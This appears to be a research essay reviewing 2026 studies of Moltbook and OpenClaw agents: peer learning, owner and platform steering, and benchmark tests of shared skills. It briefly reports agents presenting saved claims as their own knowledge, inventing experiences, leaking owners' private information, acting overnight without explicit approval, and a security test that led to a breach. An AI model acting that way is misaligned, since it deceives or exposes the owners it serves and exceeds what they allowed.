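Reading a peer's post has a lasting effect on an agent only if something outside the context window changes. The best evidence that this is possible comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an owner's request led agents to save forum claims, and the agents then acted on those claims in new sessions. The experiment also shows that such effects are hard to trace, because an agent can save a claim without its source and later present it as its own knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues call "source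 laundering".

### Cases of one agent learning from another

A study of averages can overlook the few agents that do learn. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), an essay about the site's first weekend, Scott Alexander describes how one agent, Eudaemon_0, took up an idea from another, AI-Noon. AI-Noon reminds its owner of Islamic prayer times and comments on the site's affairs in the manner of a Muslim jurist. It had written about *ikhlas*, or sincerity, and its opposite *riya*, doing good for show. Eudaemon_0 devoted a post to the distinction, applied it to agents that perform for upvotes, and then brought it up so often that Alexander calls it "monomania".

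This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Agents with the same memory system may all write about forgetting, but few would independently choose the same two terms from Islamic ethics. Eudaemon also wrote that it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a private conversation with AI-Noon. This is good evidence that one agent's idea can recur in another's posts over several days.

The Eudaemon case is weaker evidence of learning from a forum. Alexander guesses that the two agents were using a messaging app built by Eudaemon's owner, and that the app always keeps other agents' messages in the prompt. If so, the idea was only ever in Eudaemon's context window, and Eudaemon might have lost it as soon as someone removed the message. Alexander also suspects that Eudaemon had more human help than most agents. Nobody has shown that the concept affected anything Eudaemon did besides posting. Eudaemon was the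 most commented-on account in Li and colleagues' data, but even a large change in one agent would not be noticeable among thousands of others.

Alexander proposes judging Moltbook by its effects outside the forum. If an agent religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, for example, do its followers' owners find that work stops one day a week? Alexander concluded that one post that had seemed to meet this standard told an invented story. In it, an agent thanked another for a workflow that had improved its work, and said it "used to spend weeks debating" the right architecture. Agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks, so none could have done this. An agent's own report that it has learned something is poor evidence without a record of its work.

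Alexander attributes the many abandoned projects on Moltbook to a limit of the models, which at the time could complete only half of tasks that take a person about four hours. In November 2026, the research group METR estimated that public models could complete half of tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so agents today may follow up on more of what they read.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-documented case of one deployed agent teaching another a working procedure. In this two-week study, 20 researchers tested OpenClaw agents in a live environment. One agent, Doug, had learned with human help to download research papers. The researchers prompted Doug to teach Mira, an agent that ran on the same model but on a separate machine with different software.

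Doug's first instructions failed. Mira received a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, inspected it and found a bot check from the website instead of the paper. Mira also reported that its machine had no browser. Doug then suggested asking a person for the file, trying another address for the same paper, or using a browser once Mira had one. The other address worked.

This is stronger evidence than any comment on Moltbook because the result is visible. Mira failed, got advice from a peer, Doug, and then succeeded on the same machine. Mira's diagnosis also improved the advice, which can't happen when a reader silently copies a tutorial. But Mira might have found the other address without Doug, since both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same training.

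It is unknown whether the lesson lasted. Shapira and colleagues write that Doug equipped Mira for future tasks by sharing its browser setup, but the exchange they print ends when the download succeeds. They do not report that Mira installed the browser, saved a note or downloaded a paper in a later session. They present the case as a single instance, and like most of the agents' activity in the study, it began with a request from researchers.

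Another case in the study shows a lasting effect, but it came from a person rather than another agent. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a set of rules and keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher later changed the document, and Ash followed the new rules when reminded to check it. Ash also gave the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, but this does not show that Jarvis adopted the rules.

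According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents with a common goal exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board and adopted one another's methods. This happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI security test that led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

To find out whether reading peers has a lasting effect, researchers would have to control what each agent reads, then examine its files and later work. Forum data alone isn't enough because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains, outsiders can't reach an agent's configuration files through Moltbook. Researchers would need the owners' consent, or could start with simulated owners and a private copy of the forum like the one Zhang and colleagues built.

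Researchers might begin with 40 practical tips that agents rarely follow already and whose use would be visible in an agent's logs. For each agent, they would choose 20 of the tips at random and put them in its feed as ordinary posts. The other 20 would serve as the comparison, so differences between owners, models and jobs would largely cancel out. Each agent would need its own copy of the forum, because otherwise an agent that had seen a tip could mention it to one that wasn't supposed to see it.

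Agents that don't receive the tips should read unrelated posts of the same length, so that all the agents read the same amount. *When Context Hurts* (2026), which tested ways of handing knowledge from one team of agents to another, used a similar control. It compared five kinds of useful material, such as design documents and code, with an unrelated technical document and with no material. Another group could receive the tips as plain notes with no author, following Hu and Qu. If this group used the tips as often as agents that read them in a peer's posts, the effect would come from the information rather than the presence of a peer.

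The researchers would copy each agent's files before it read anything. Afterwards they would look for new entries in its memory files, newly installed or newly written skills, and new scheduled jobs. About a week later, they would give the agent tasks in which the tips would help, without mentioning them, and people who did not know which tips it had seen would read the logs. The main result would be

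effect = share of seen tips used − share of unseen tips used.

Researchers should measure how reading peers' posts affects an agent's behavior in the same session, in a new session, and in a new session after restoring the agent's files to their state before it read the posts. Reading a post does not alter the model, so restoring the files would show whether any lasting change was stored in them.

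| Effect in the same session | Effect in a new session | Effect with the old files restored | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The post mattered only while it was in the context window |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent stored the lesson in its files |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner or the forum supplied the lesson again |
| No | Yes | No | The agent saved the lesson and used it when a suitable task came up |

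The number of agents needed depends on the size of the effect. If agents use a tip 5% of the time without having seen it and 25% of the time after seeing it, about 46 independent observations in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rises only to 10%, each condition would need about 430. Forty tips given to one agent do not count as 40 independent observations, because an agent that saves one tip is likely to save others. Usman and Williamson had a similar problem with agents that read one another's posts, so they treated each complete run as a single observation.

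Simulated owners would make the experiment cheaper, but they would leave out one way tips spread. A real owner may see a post about podcasts and ask for one the next day. The agent would then have a new skill and a new daily routine, and its files might look the same as if it had decided to build the skill itself. The researchers would therefore need to record owners' requests as well.

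## Who steers the agents: owners, the platform operator or peers

Agents can appear to learn from their peers when something else, such as an owner's request, is influencing them. If hundreds of agents begin writing about overnight projects in the same week, they may have read one another's posts, but they may also have fetched the same new instructions from Moltbook or work for people with similar interests. Visitors to the forum can easily overestimate how much the agents influence each other because they see the posts but few of the instructions behind them.

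### Moltbook's checklist

Moltbook's operator steers agents mainly through `heartbeat.md`, an instruction file that the agents fetch on each visit. Visits were at first at least four hours apart, but *Form Without Function* quotes a version of the rule that sets the interval at 30 minutes. The model reads the file as a list of steps, such as looking at the feed, commenting on a post and perhaps writing one, and carries them out with its tools. The operator can edit the file without any owner's approval.

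Zerhoudi and colleagues treated such edits as natural experiments. They collected 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files, dated 30 January to 5 March, from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found six changes. They compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

| Date | Change | What happened next |
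|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Caps on agents in their first 24 hours | A new agent's first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 (−88%) |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the general submolt | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day (−83%) |
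| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day (+160%) |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day (−48%) |

The paper concludes that hard limits work immediately, while agents ignore soft advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. This makes sense because a server can refuse a comment that exceeds the limit, whatever the model outputs. The model still has to follow a checklist step, but that step is in its context on every visit. Advice in `skill.md` often isn't, because OpenClaw loads only a skill's name and description until the agent opens the file.

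Upvoting is the best example of advice that agents ignored. `skill.md` recommended it long before the March checklist made it a step. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The same redesign made answering comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short for a change to appear, but so far there is little sign that adding a step to the checklist is enough to change what agents do.

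The paper also classifies the March redesign as a hard limit and attributes the drop in posts to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". But that line is also advice, and it differs from the older advice mainly in where the agent finds it.

### Other explanations for the shifts

Every agent received the new files at the same time, so no comparable group was still following the old ones. Anything else that happened in the same week could explain a shift. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that a security breach took the site offline from 1 to 3 February, just after the comment limit. On 5 February, the day visits became more frequent, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments.

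The 88% fall in new agents' activity is the paper's strongest evidence for hard limits, but it is difficult to interpret. The caps allowed 3 posts and 20 comments on an agent's first day. After the caps took effect, new agents averaged 3.6 first-day posts, so either some agents got past the cap or the study's "first day" was longer than 24 hours. Almost all of the fall was in actions other than posting. These dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below what the cap allowed.

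The mix of newcomers had probably changed as well. Their number nearly tripled, from 24,478 to 68,629, during a wave of automated posts about minting crypto tokens. An account that only mints tokens has no reason to comment, even without a cap.

The crypto ban probably did much less than the 83% suggests. Crypto made up 40.5% of posts in the general submolt before the ban and 35.7% afterwards, so the number of other posts there was

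before: 24,055 ÷ 0.405 − 24,055 ≈ 35,300 a day

after: 4,167 ÷ 0.357 − 4,167 ≈ 7,500 a day.

Posts that the ban did not cover therefore fell by 79%, almost as much as the posts it did cover.

Most of the increase after 25 February was in posts that had not passed the puzzle. Posts that passed rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while those still pending rose from 3,500 to 21,100. Some agents may have posted again when their first attempt did not appear. The looser rules on following took effect the same day, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes, though it is hard to see why following more agents would make an agent post more.

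Posting then fell by 48% from this raised level, but it stayed above the 12,176 posts a day seen in the week before 25 February. Part of the fall may just have been the end of a surge. The date of the redesign is also uncertain, because the first archived copy is from 5 March.

Moltbook's operator could run a much better test by giving the old checklist to a random half of the agents. The operator can clearly steer agents, but without such a test, the percentages are poor estimates of each edit's effect.

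The operator also suggests what to write about. According to Ning Li, the early `skill.md` included suggestions to "share something you helped your human with today" or ask for advice on a tricky problem. The email-to-podcast post fits the first suggestion. Only about 2.5% of posts clearly matched the suggestions, but they received almost five times as many upvotes as the rest. Some of the most popular examples of agents teaching one another may therefore have begun with a prompt from the platform.

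### What owners set

Owners choose the model and can write the files that describe an agent's character and working rules. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested these settings with 13 OpenClaw agents on the live site. One agent kept the defaults, four had different identity files, four ran on different models, and four had different versions of `AGENTS.md`, the file of operating rules. These versions differed in how freely the agent could act and whether it kept its memory between sessions. The more restricted agents had to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity.

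All 13 agents followed the same seven-step checklist every 20 minutes for a week, which gave about 400 sessions each. The nine outside the model group ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Agents | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Different identity files | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23.4 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
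| Different models | 96 to 216 | 0 to 2.6 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Different operating rules | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

The identity file had the largest effect on style. Oracle, an agent with instructions to make rare and confident statements, averaged nine words, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian asked the most questions and disagreed most often. These results fit the inertia that Li and colleagues found in agents' writing, since OpenClaw reloads the identity file every session, which would keep an agent's style stable.

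The size of the effect depends partly on how extreme the team made the characters. The team also started each of these agents' sessions with a prompt to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", a reminder that an ordinary owner's agent would not get. It prompted the agents in the model group only to engage with the platform, so they differed from the default agent in both prompt and model.

Each condition had only one agent, so smaller differences may be chance. For example, the restricted agent without memory used 11 submolts and the one with memory used 4. The team suggests that memory makes an agent settle into favourite communities. But of the two agents with more freedom, the one with memory used more submolts, 8 compared with 5.

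The experiment is good evidence that an owner can shape how an agent writes even while it reads thousands of posts by others. It is weaker evidence about what agents learn, because the team did not vary the posts or measure the agents' other work. Explainer and Oracle could have learned the same procedure and described it at different lengths, Explainer in 261 words and Oracle in nine.

### Do agents resemble their owners?

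Few owners write such deliberate characters, but agents may still resemble their owners. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 agents' posts from Moltbook's first week with their owners' posts on Twitter. They measured 43 features, such as topics, tone and use of pronouns, and found a statistically significant correlation between agent and owner for 37 of them. None of these correlations remained when they paired agents with owners at random.

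Agents' posts only weakly resemble their owners' tweets. The median correlation was 0.067, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest, for the use of capital letters, was 0.174, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation between agents. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the team had at most ten tweets per owner and the typical agent had written two posts.

Some of these accounts may have been people posting through their agents, which would make the agents resemble their owners without any transfer. But 36 of the 37 correlations remained when the team removed 942 agents whose timing looked human, and 32 remained under a stricter filter that removed 2,142. The correlations also largely persisted among agents with no public profile text. Luo and colleagues think that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. That is plausible, but some owners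 may have written their preferences into the agents' identity files, which outsiders cannot see.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that an owner's identity has no measurable effect, because they found only 1.9% overlap between the profile texts of owners and agents. This is weaker evidence, because profile texts are short and 71% of the owners had neither a profile text nor a picture. An owner and an agent could also have entirely different profiles and still post about the same subjects.

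Even a weak resemblance between agents and their owners complicates claims that agents influence each other. Two owners who trade crypto will tend to have agents that write about trading, and those agents may find and comment on each other's posts. Their similarity would look like peer influence even though it existed before they met.

### Estimates of human steering

Ning Li tried to detect owners' direct involvement from timing alone. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person asks for a post at any time. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, the study divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean:

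CoV = s / x̄.

The study classed 15.3% of the agents as autonomous, with a coefficient of variation below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced, with a coefficient above 1. The other 29.9% were unclear. The method could not classify the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts.

The test for autonomy is too strict. Suppose an agent visits on a regular timer but posts only when it has something to say, with probability p on each visit. Its CoV will be about √(1 − p), so it will count as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on one visit in ten would have a CoV of about 0.95 and be classed as unclear, even if its owner never intervened.

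The shutdown creates another problem. If an agent posts every four hours, with 18 gaps of that length and one of 48 hours while the site is offline, then

mean gap = (18 × 4 + 48) ÷ 19 ≈ 6.3 hours

CoV ≈ 9.8 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 1.6.

Unless the study removed the shutdown from its intervals, this perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced. The change on 5 February from visits every four hours to visits every 30 minutes could have the same effect.

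The study uses the shutdown to validate its method, because Moltbook reset every agent's login and owners had to restore access. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself would have raised the irregularity scores of agents that were active both before and after it. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the restart. In one place human-influenced agents return first, and in another the agents with regular timing resume before people re-engage.

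The method can also mistake human-steered posts for autonomous ones. A script that posts the same advertisement every hour looks autonomous, although a person wrote every word. An owner who steers an agent through its identity file does not affect when it posts. Neither the 54.8% figure nor the 15% to 20% that Chen and colleagues suggested is therefore a reliable estimate, but both make it unsafe to assume that an agent wrote a given post on its own initiative.

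People could also post without going through an agent. Ning Li cites reports that Moltbook's exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registrations. A tip typed by a person may be just as useful to the agent that reads it, but that agent is then learning from a person rather than from another agent.

### Who writes the skills

The same problem affects skill registries. A registry shows agents learning from each other only if one agent wrote a skill from its own experience and another agent used it. The skill could instead come from a person, or from an agent whose owner asked for it. No count appears to separate these cases. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.8 million skill files from GitHub in July and lists the number that agents create or maintain as an open question.

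The nearest figure comes from *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 6,957 changes to skills on GitHub and found the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of them. For other changes in the same projects, the share was 40.5%, so agents seem to help with skills about as often as with other files. Some tools leave no signature, so the true share may be higher. But a signature doesn't show whether the agent decided to make the change or a programmer told it to.

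People are in charge in most known cases of machine-written skills. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library whose authors usually start from a language model's draft, then review the text by hand and test the procedure where they can. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates skills from source documents, one document at a time. A model writes much of the text in both projects, but neither project starts from a lesson an agent learned while working for its owner.

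People are often involved in publishing skills, too. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) report in *From Registry to Repository* that the registry skills.sh lists only skills that developers explicitly add. They matched 3,709 skills in software projects to originals on the registry, and 70% were nearly word-for-word copies. This is good evidence that procedures spread, but the developers who run the projects may have chosen which ones to copy.

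Copying makes it even harder to trace who wrote a skill on ClawHub. *I read 47,094 ClawHub skills so your agent doesn’t have to*, an analysis in a Substack newsletter, found that nearly 7,000 skills were exact copies of others. Different accounts had published one "self-improving agent" template 57 times. These copies could come from agents adopting a peer's idea or from people trying to attract downloads. *SkillCODER* (2026) cites a security audit that found no record on the platform of which skills derive from others.

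Session logs from an owner's private copy of OpenClaw could provide better evidence of who steers the agents than any registry. If a log showed an agent writing a skill after a difficult task, without its owner asking for one, the skill would be the agent's own. Evidence of peer influence would also require a second log showing another agent finding and using that skill.

### Building while the owner sleeps

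"The Nightly Build", the post about fixing small annoyances overnight, is a good test of peer influence because it encourages agents to act without being asked. If the agent that promised to set this up did so, it got a new routine from a peer's suggestion. But no study has inspected that agent's machine or counted how many others created such a job.

A new overnight job would not prove that the post influenced the agent either. OpenClaw's default identity file, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, already contains instructions to "be resourceful before asking" and to be bold with internal actions such as reading and organising. OpenClaw also wakes the agent regularly for a "Proactive check". An agent could begin fixing things overnight because of these defaults, or because its owner had once complained about a slow task. The post would be the likely cause only if agents that had read it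 created such jobs more often than similar agents that had not.

Owners may have permitted such a routine without realising it. An agent allowed to schedule jobs and edit files can build things at night, even if its owner never agreed to that particular use.

| What the agent does | What the owner has permitted | How the owner could find out | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a rewritten Moltbook checklist | Regular visits to the site | Read the current file on Moltbook's server | Delete the entry from the agent's own checklist |
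| Installs a skill | Installing skills in general | Look in the skills folder | Remove the skill |
| Starts an overnight job | Scheduling jobs and editing files | Look at the list of scheduled jobs | Delete the job and restore any changed files |
| Publishes a post | Posting in general | Read the agent's public profile | Remove the post, though others may have copied it |

Under the default identity file, the agent should ask before acting externally when in doubt, and tell its owner if it changes the file. These are only instructions, so an agent could fail to follow them in a long session. An owner who wants to be certain that the file won't be changed this way can remove the agent's permission to edit it, as Wilson and colleagues did to keep their agents' characters from drifting.

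Deleting a routine doesn't always reverse its effects. An owner can delete an overnight job in seconds, but needs a backup to restore the files it changed and can't recall the emails it sent. In Moltbook's first week, 34.6% of the agents that Luo and colleagues studied revealed sensitive personal information about their owners that was not in the agents' public profiles, ranging from work details to health and finances.

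## Whether shared skills make agents more capable

An owner who lets an agent install other agents' skills presumably expects better work in return. Researchers can test this without a forum, by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a skill while keeping its configuration (the model and the harness) the same. The difference is the skill's utility:

skill utility = P(with the skill) − P(without it),

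where P is the pass rate. Cheng and colleagues work out P by taking the share of runs that pass on each task and averaging those shares over all the tasks.

A skill can cover the right subject and still make an agent perform worse. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 to add four automated workflows to a software project, in a folder named `ci/`. They gave it a skill called `github-actions-templates`, which includes a template for this kind of workflow, but the template's first line puts the file in a different folder, `.github/workflows/`.

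Without the skill, the agent put the files where the task required and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it copied the template's location, and 14 checks failed because the files were missing from `ci/`. Scored by the share of checks passed, the utility on this task was

2/16 − 16/16 = 12.5% − 100% = −87.5 points.

The same mistake on two other tasks brought the average over the skill's ten tasks to −22.8 points.

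### Gains from hand-picked skills

Skills help most clearly when people choose them for the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, each with one or more skills that an expert considered suitable. In the latest results, these skills raised the average pass rate across 18 configurations from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

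The gain from skills was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering, at 11.6. In one task, the agent had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill for the task made up their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions that fit it, and agents that had it passed 68.5% of the time.

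These gains are probably larger than an owner should expect from a typical skill. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

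Cheng and colleagues tested their 232 skills on the same 87 tasks, using three models in three harnesses. They ran each task three times with the skills and three times without, and told the agents that had the skills to consult them.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 42.2% | 54.0% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 30.7% | 47.9% | 17.2 |
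| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 24.1% | 43.7% | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 34.1% | 44.4% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 35.6% | 50.2% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode | 36.4% | 48.3% | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Codex | 2.3% | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenClaw | 3.4% | 17.2% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 13.4% | 24.5% | 11.1 |

All nine configurations improved, by 12.8 points on average, which is good evidence that suitable skills help. The size of the gain is less certain. Both teams tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, but Li and colleagues found a gain of 19.7 points, while Cheng and colleagues found 11.9. Different settings or versions of the benchmark might explain the difference.

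Agents also did better when told how to combine their skills. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues added a plan listing which skill to use at each step and which files to pass to the next. Pass rates were 6.5 to 11.4 points higher than with the same skills and no plan in the three configurations they tested.

One of these tasks is to turn photographs of receipts into a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all nine runs with less detailed instructions and passed all three with the full plan, which told it to save the text it read from each photograph. In one of the passing runs, it went back to that text, corrected the extracted fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet. But the researchers wrote the plans by hand for each task, so an agent that only installs the skills would not get this benefit.

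### When a skill moves to another agent

On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate in some of the nine configurations and lowered it in others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on which model and harness it runs on. This is plausible, but each condition was run only three times, so chance could produce this many mixed results.

Suppose that a skill has no effect and that every configuration passes a task half the time. The chance that three runs with the skill and three without it have the same number of passes is

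(1² + 3² + 3² + 1²) ÷ 64 ≈ 31%,

so a configuration will show a false gain about 34% of the time and a false loss equally often. The chance of seeing at least one of each among nine configurations is

1 − 2 × 0.656⁹ + 0.3125⁹ ≈ 95%.

Even if every configuration passes only one run in ten, the chance is about 75%. The real figure is lower, probably because many configurations always pass or always fail a given task.

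The execution traces are better evidence because they show how a sound procedure can hinder an agent. In the scheduling task `exam-block-sequencing`, the agent can use any method, but the task's skills recommend integer programming, in which the agent writes the problem as equations and a solver searches for the best whole-number answer. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills. In one, it started with a workable schedule and improved it through many small changes.

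With the skills, DeepSeek ran out of time in all three runs. In one, it left some terms out of its equations, corrected the equations, and then spent the rest of the run debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and harness. Its solver also stopped early in one run, but GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method, kept a workable schedule and checked its files before finishing. The skills gave DeepSeek a harder method than it needed and left less time for one it could already use.

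Li and colleagues found similar problems when they read traces from some of the 13 tasks on which skills lowered the average pass rate. `exam-block-sequencing` tied for the largest loss, at 7.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that skill authors state when a skill does not apply and include a simpler fallback method.

In Han and colleagues' tests, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41.3 points. Without the skill, the agent installed the tool in only four of ten tasks, and in the other six it submitted code without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tool and ran the tests every time. The other three configurations installed the tool in nine or ten tasks even without the skill, and adding it changed their scores by between −9.5 and +8.0 points.

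Across all 98 skills that Han and colleagues tested, a skill's effect in one configuration barely correlated with its effect in another (−0.11 to 0.21). For 40 skills, the effect changed sign when the same model was moved from Codex to Claude Code. However, the researchers ran each task only once per condition, and most skills had almost no measurable effect, so noise would produce much the same pattern. The Vitest case is more convincing because the logs show what changed.

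Most Moltbook agents share a harness, but their owners choose different models, and one model may need to be given a procedure that another already follows by default. An honest recommendation on a forum therefore applies mainly to agents like the one that posted it.

### Typical public skills

Han and colleagues chose their 98 software skills from a public marketplace. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks that the skill was supposed to help with. The team ran every task with and without the skill in four configurations, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

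In statistical tests, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results among 98 skills. Two of the six are more convincing because their effects were large and went in the same direction in all four configurations. `viper-configuration` raised scores by 17.7 points by getting agents to use a standard library for reading settings, which half the runs without the skill never did. `asyncio-patterns` lowered them by 17.0 points.

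Poor retrieval can't explain the difference between this result and SkillsBench's, because the team loaded each skill at the start of the run. The agents already passed about three-quarters of the checks without help, on programming work that their training probably covered well. The task descriptions also listed the acceptance criteria, so the agents may already have had much of the information in the skill. Nobody had screened the tasks for ones where skills make a difference.

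Cheng and colleagues tested typical public skills on harder tasks. For each of the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they searched their filtered collection of 37,596 public skills, excluding copies of the benchmark's own skills. They found 200 candidates by keyword, narrowed these to 50 by comparing meaning, and had Claude Opus 4.6 read the 50 and choose the five most relevant. The last column of the table shows the results after the team reranked the five by a different method.

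| Model and harness | No skill | Benchmark's own skill | Average of five public skills | Most relevant public skill | Top skill after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 39.1% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

On average, the public skills added 4.4 points and the benchmark's own skills added 10.1. Qwen scored lower with the most relevant public skill than with no skill. These figures are probably the best available estimate of how much a registry can help agents, though they cover only 23 tasks and the researchers, rather than the agents, searched for the skills.

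The skill ranked most relevant was not always the most useful. In 16 of 69 combinations of task and configuration (23.19%), at least one lower-ranked skill had a higher pass rate. Some of these results must be luck, because the top-ranked skill had only three runs and was compared with four others.

A relevant skill can fall short, as in one task where the agent must clean up laboratory data by removing incomplete records, standardising number formats and using normal ranges to identify values in the wrong unit. The first choice, `medical-unit-converter`, can convert a value only when the agent already knows both units. The second, `clinical-data-cleaner`, also has steps for incomplete records and suspicious values.

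To find such differences, the team used Claude Opus 4.6 to divide each task into basic operations and judge how well each skill supported them:

score = (F + 0.5P − C) ÷ n,

where n is the number of operations, F is how many the skill fully supports, P is how many it partly supports, and C is how many it handles in a way that breaks the task's rules. Choosing the skill with the highest score instead of the most relevant one raised the pass rate by 4.35 points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and by 5.80 points for Qwen. Each rate is based on 23 × 3 = 69 runs, so the gains come to

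3 ÷ 69 = 4.35%

4 ÷ 69 = 5.80%.

The new ranking raised the total number of passes in 207 runs from 67 to 77. The idea is sensible, but the team developed the method after looking at the tasks used in these runs, and acknowledges that it needs testing on others.

### Skills that agents write themselves

To teach one another, agents must be able to write useful skills. Li and colleagues had an agent study each task and write skills for it without solving it, then gave those skills to a fresh agent.

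| Model and harness | No skill | Agent's own skills | Hand-picked skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, of which missing runs could account for only one to three. Bad writing was only part of the cause. In 10 of the 12 runs the team examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, both stages shared a workspace, and in at least one case writing the skill used up the run before the second agent had produced anything.

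Some of the skills that agents did use contained errors stated as fact. One gave a 3D model's units as millimetres, which made the agent's answer for the object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The team later changed the check to accept answers based on millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous. The most successful skill the team examined was little more than an answer key, because its author had seen the task's files and listed the exact faults to fix.

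Agents in this test wrote their skills before they had any experience of the task. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with writing a skill after a first attempt, using 100 tasks such as processing invoices, analysing logs and converting data. After the first attempt, the agent wrote a skill based on the task, its grade, previews of its output and a summary of what it had done. A fresh run then repeated the task with the skill. The table also counts the skills agents wrote after their first attempts.

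| Harness and model | No skill | Skill written beforehand | Skill written after a first run | Skills from first runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanobot, GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 100 |
| nanobot, Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% | 39 |
| nanobot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0 |
| nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99 |
| nanobot, GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 82 |
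| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 18.1% | 1.1% | 0 |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.6-Plus | 19.2% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 22 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M2.7 | 18.9% | 17.0% | 19.1% | 20 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 19.1% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 20 |

The three collapses in the fourth column are the most striking results, but they are little evidence of the skills' quality, because in each case the agent wrote no skills. The second run should therefore have gone about as well as the first. A fault in the procedure is a more likely cause than poor or unsuitable skills, the explanation Peng and colleagues favour for most of the losses.

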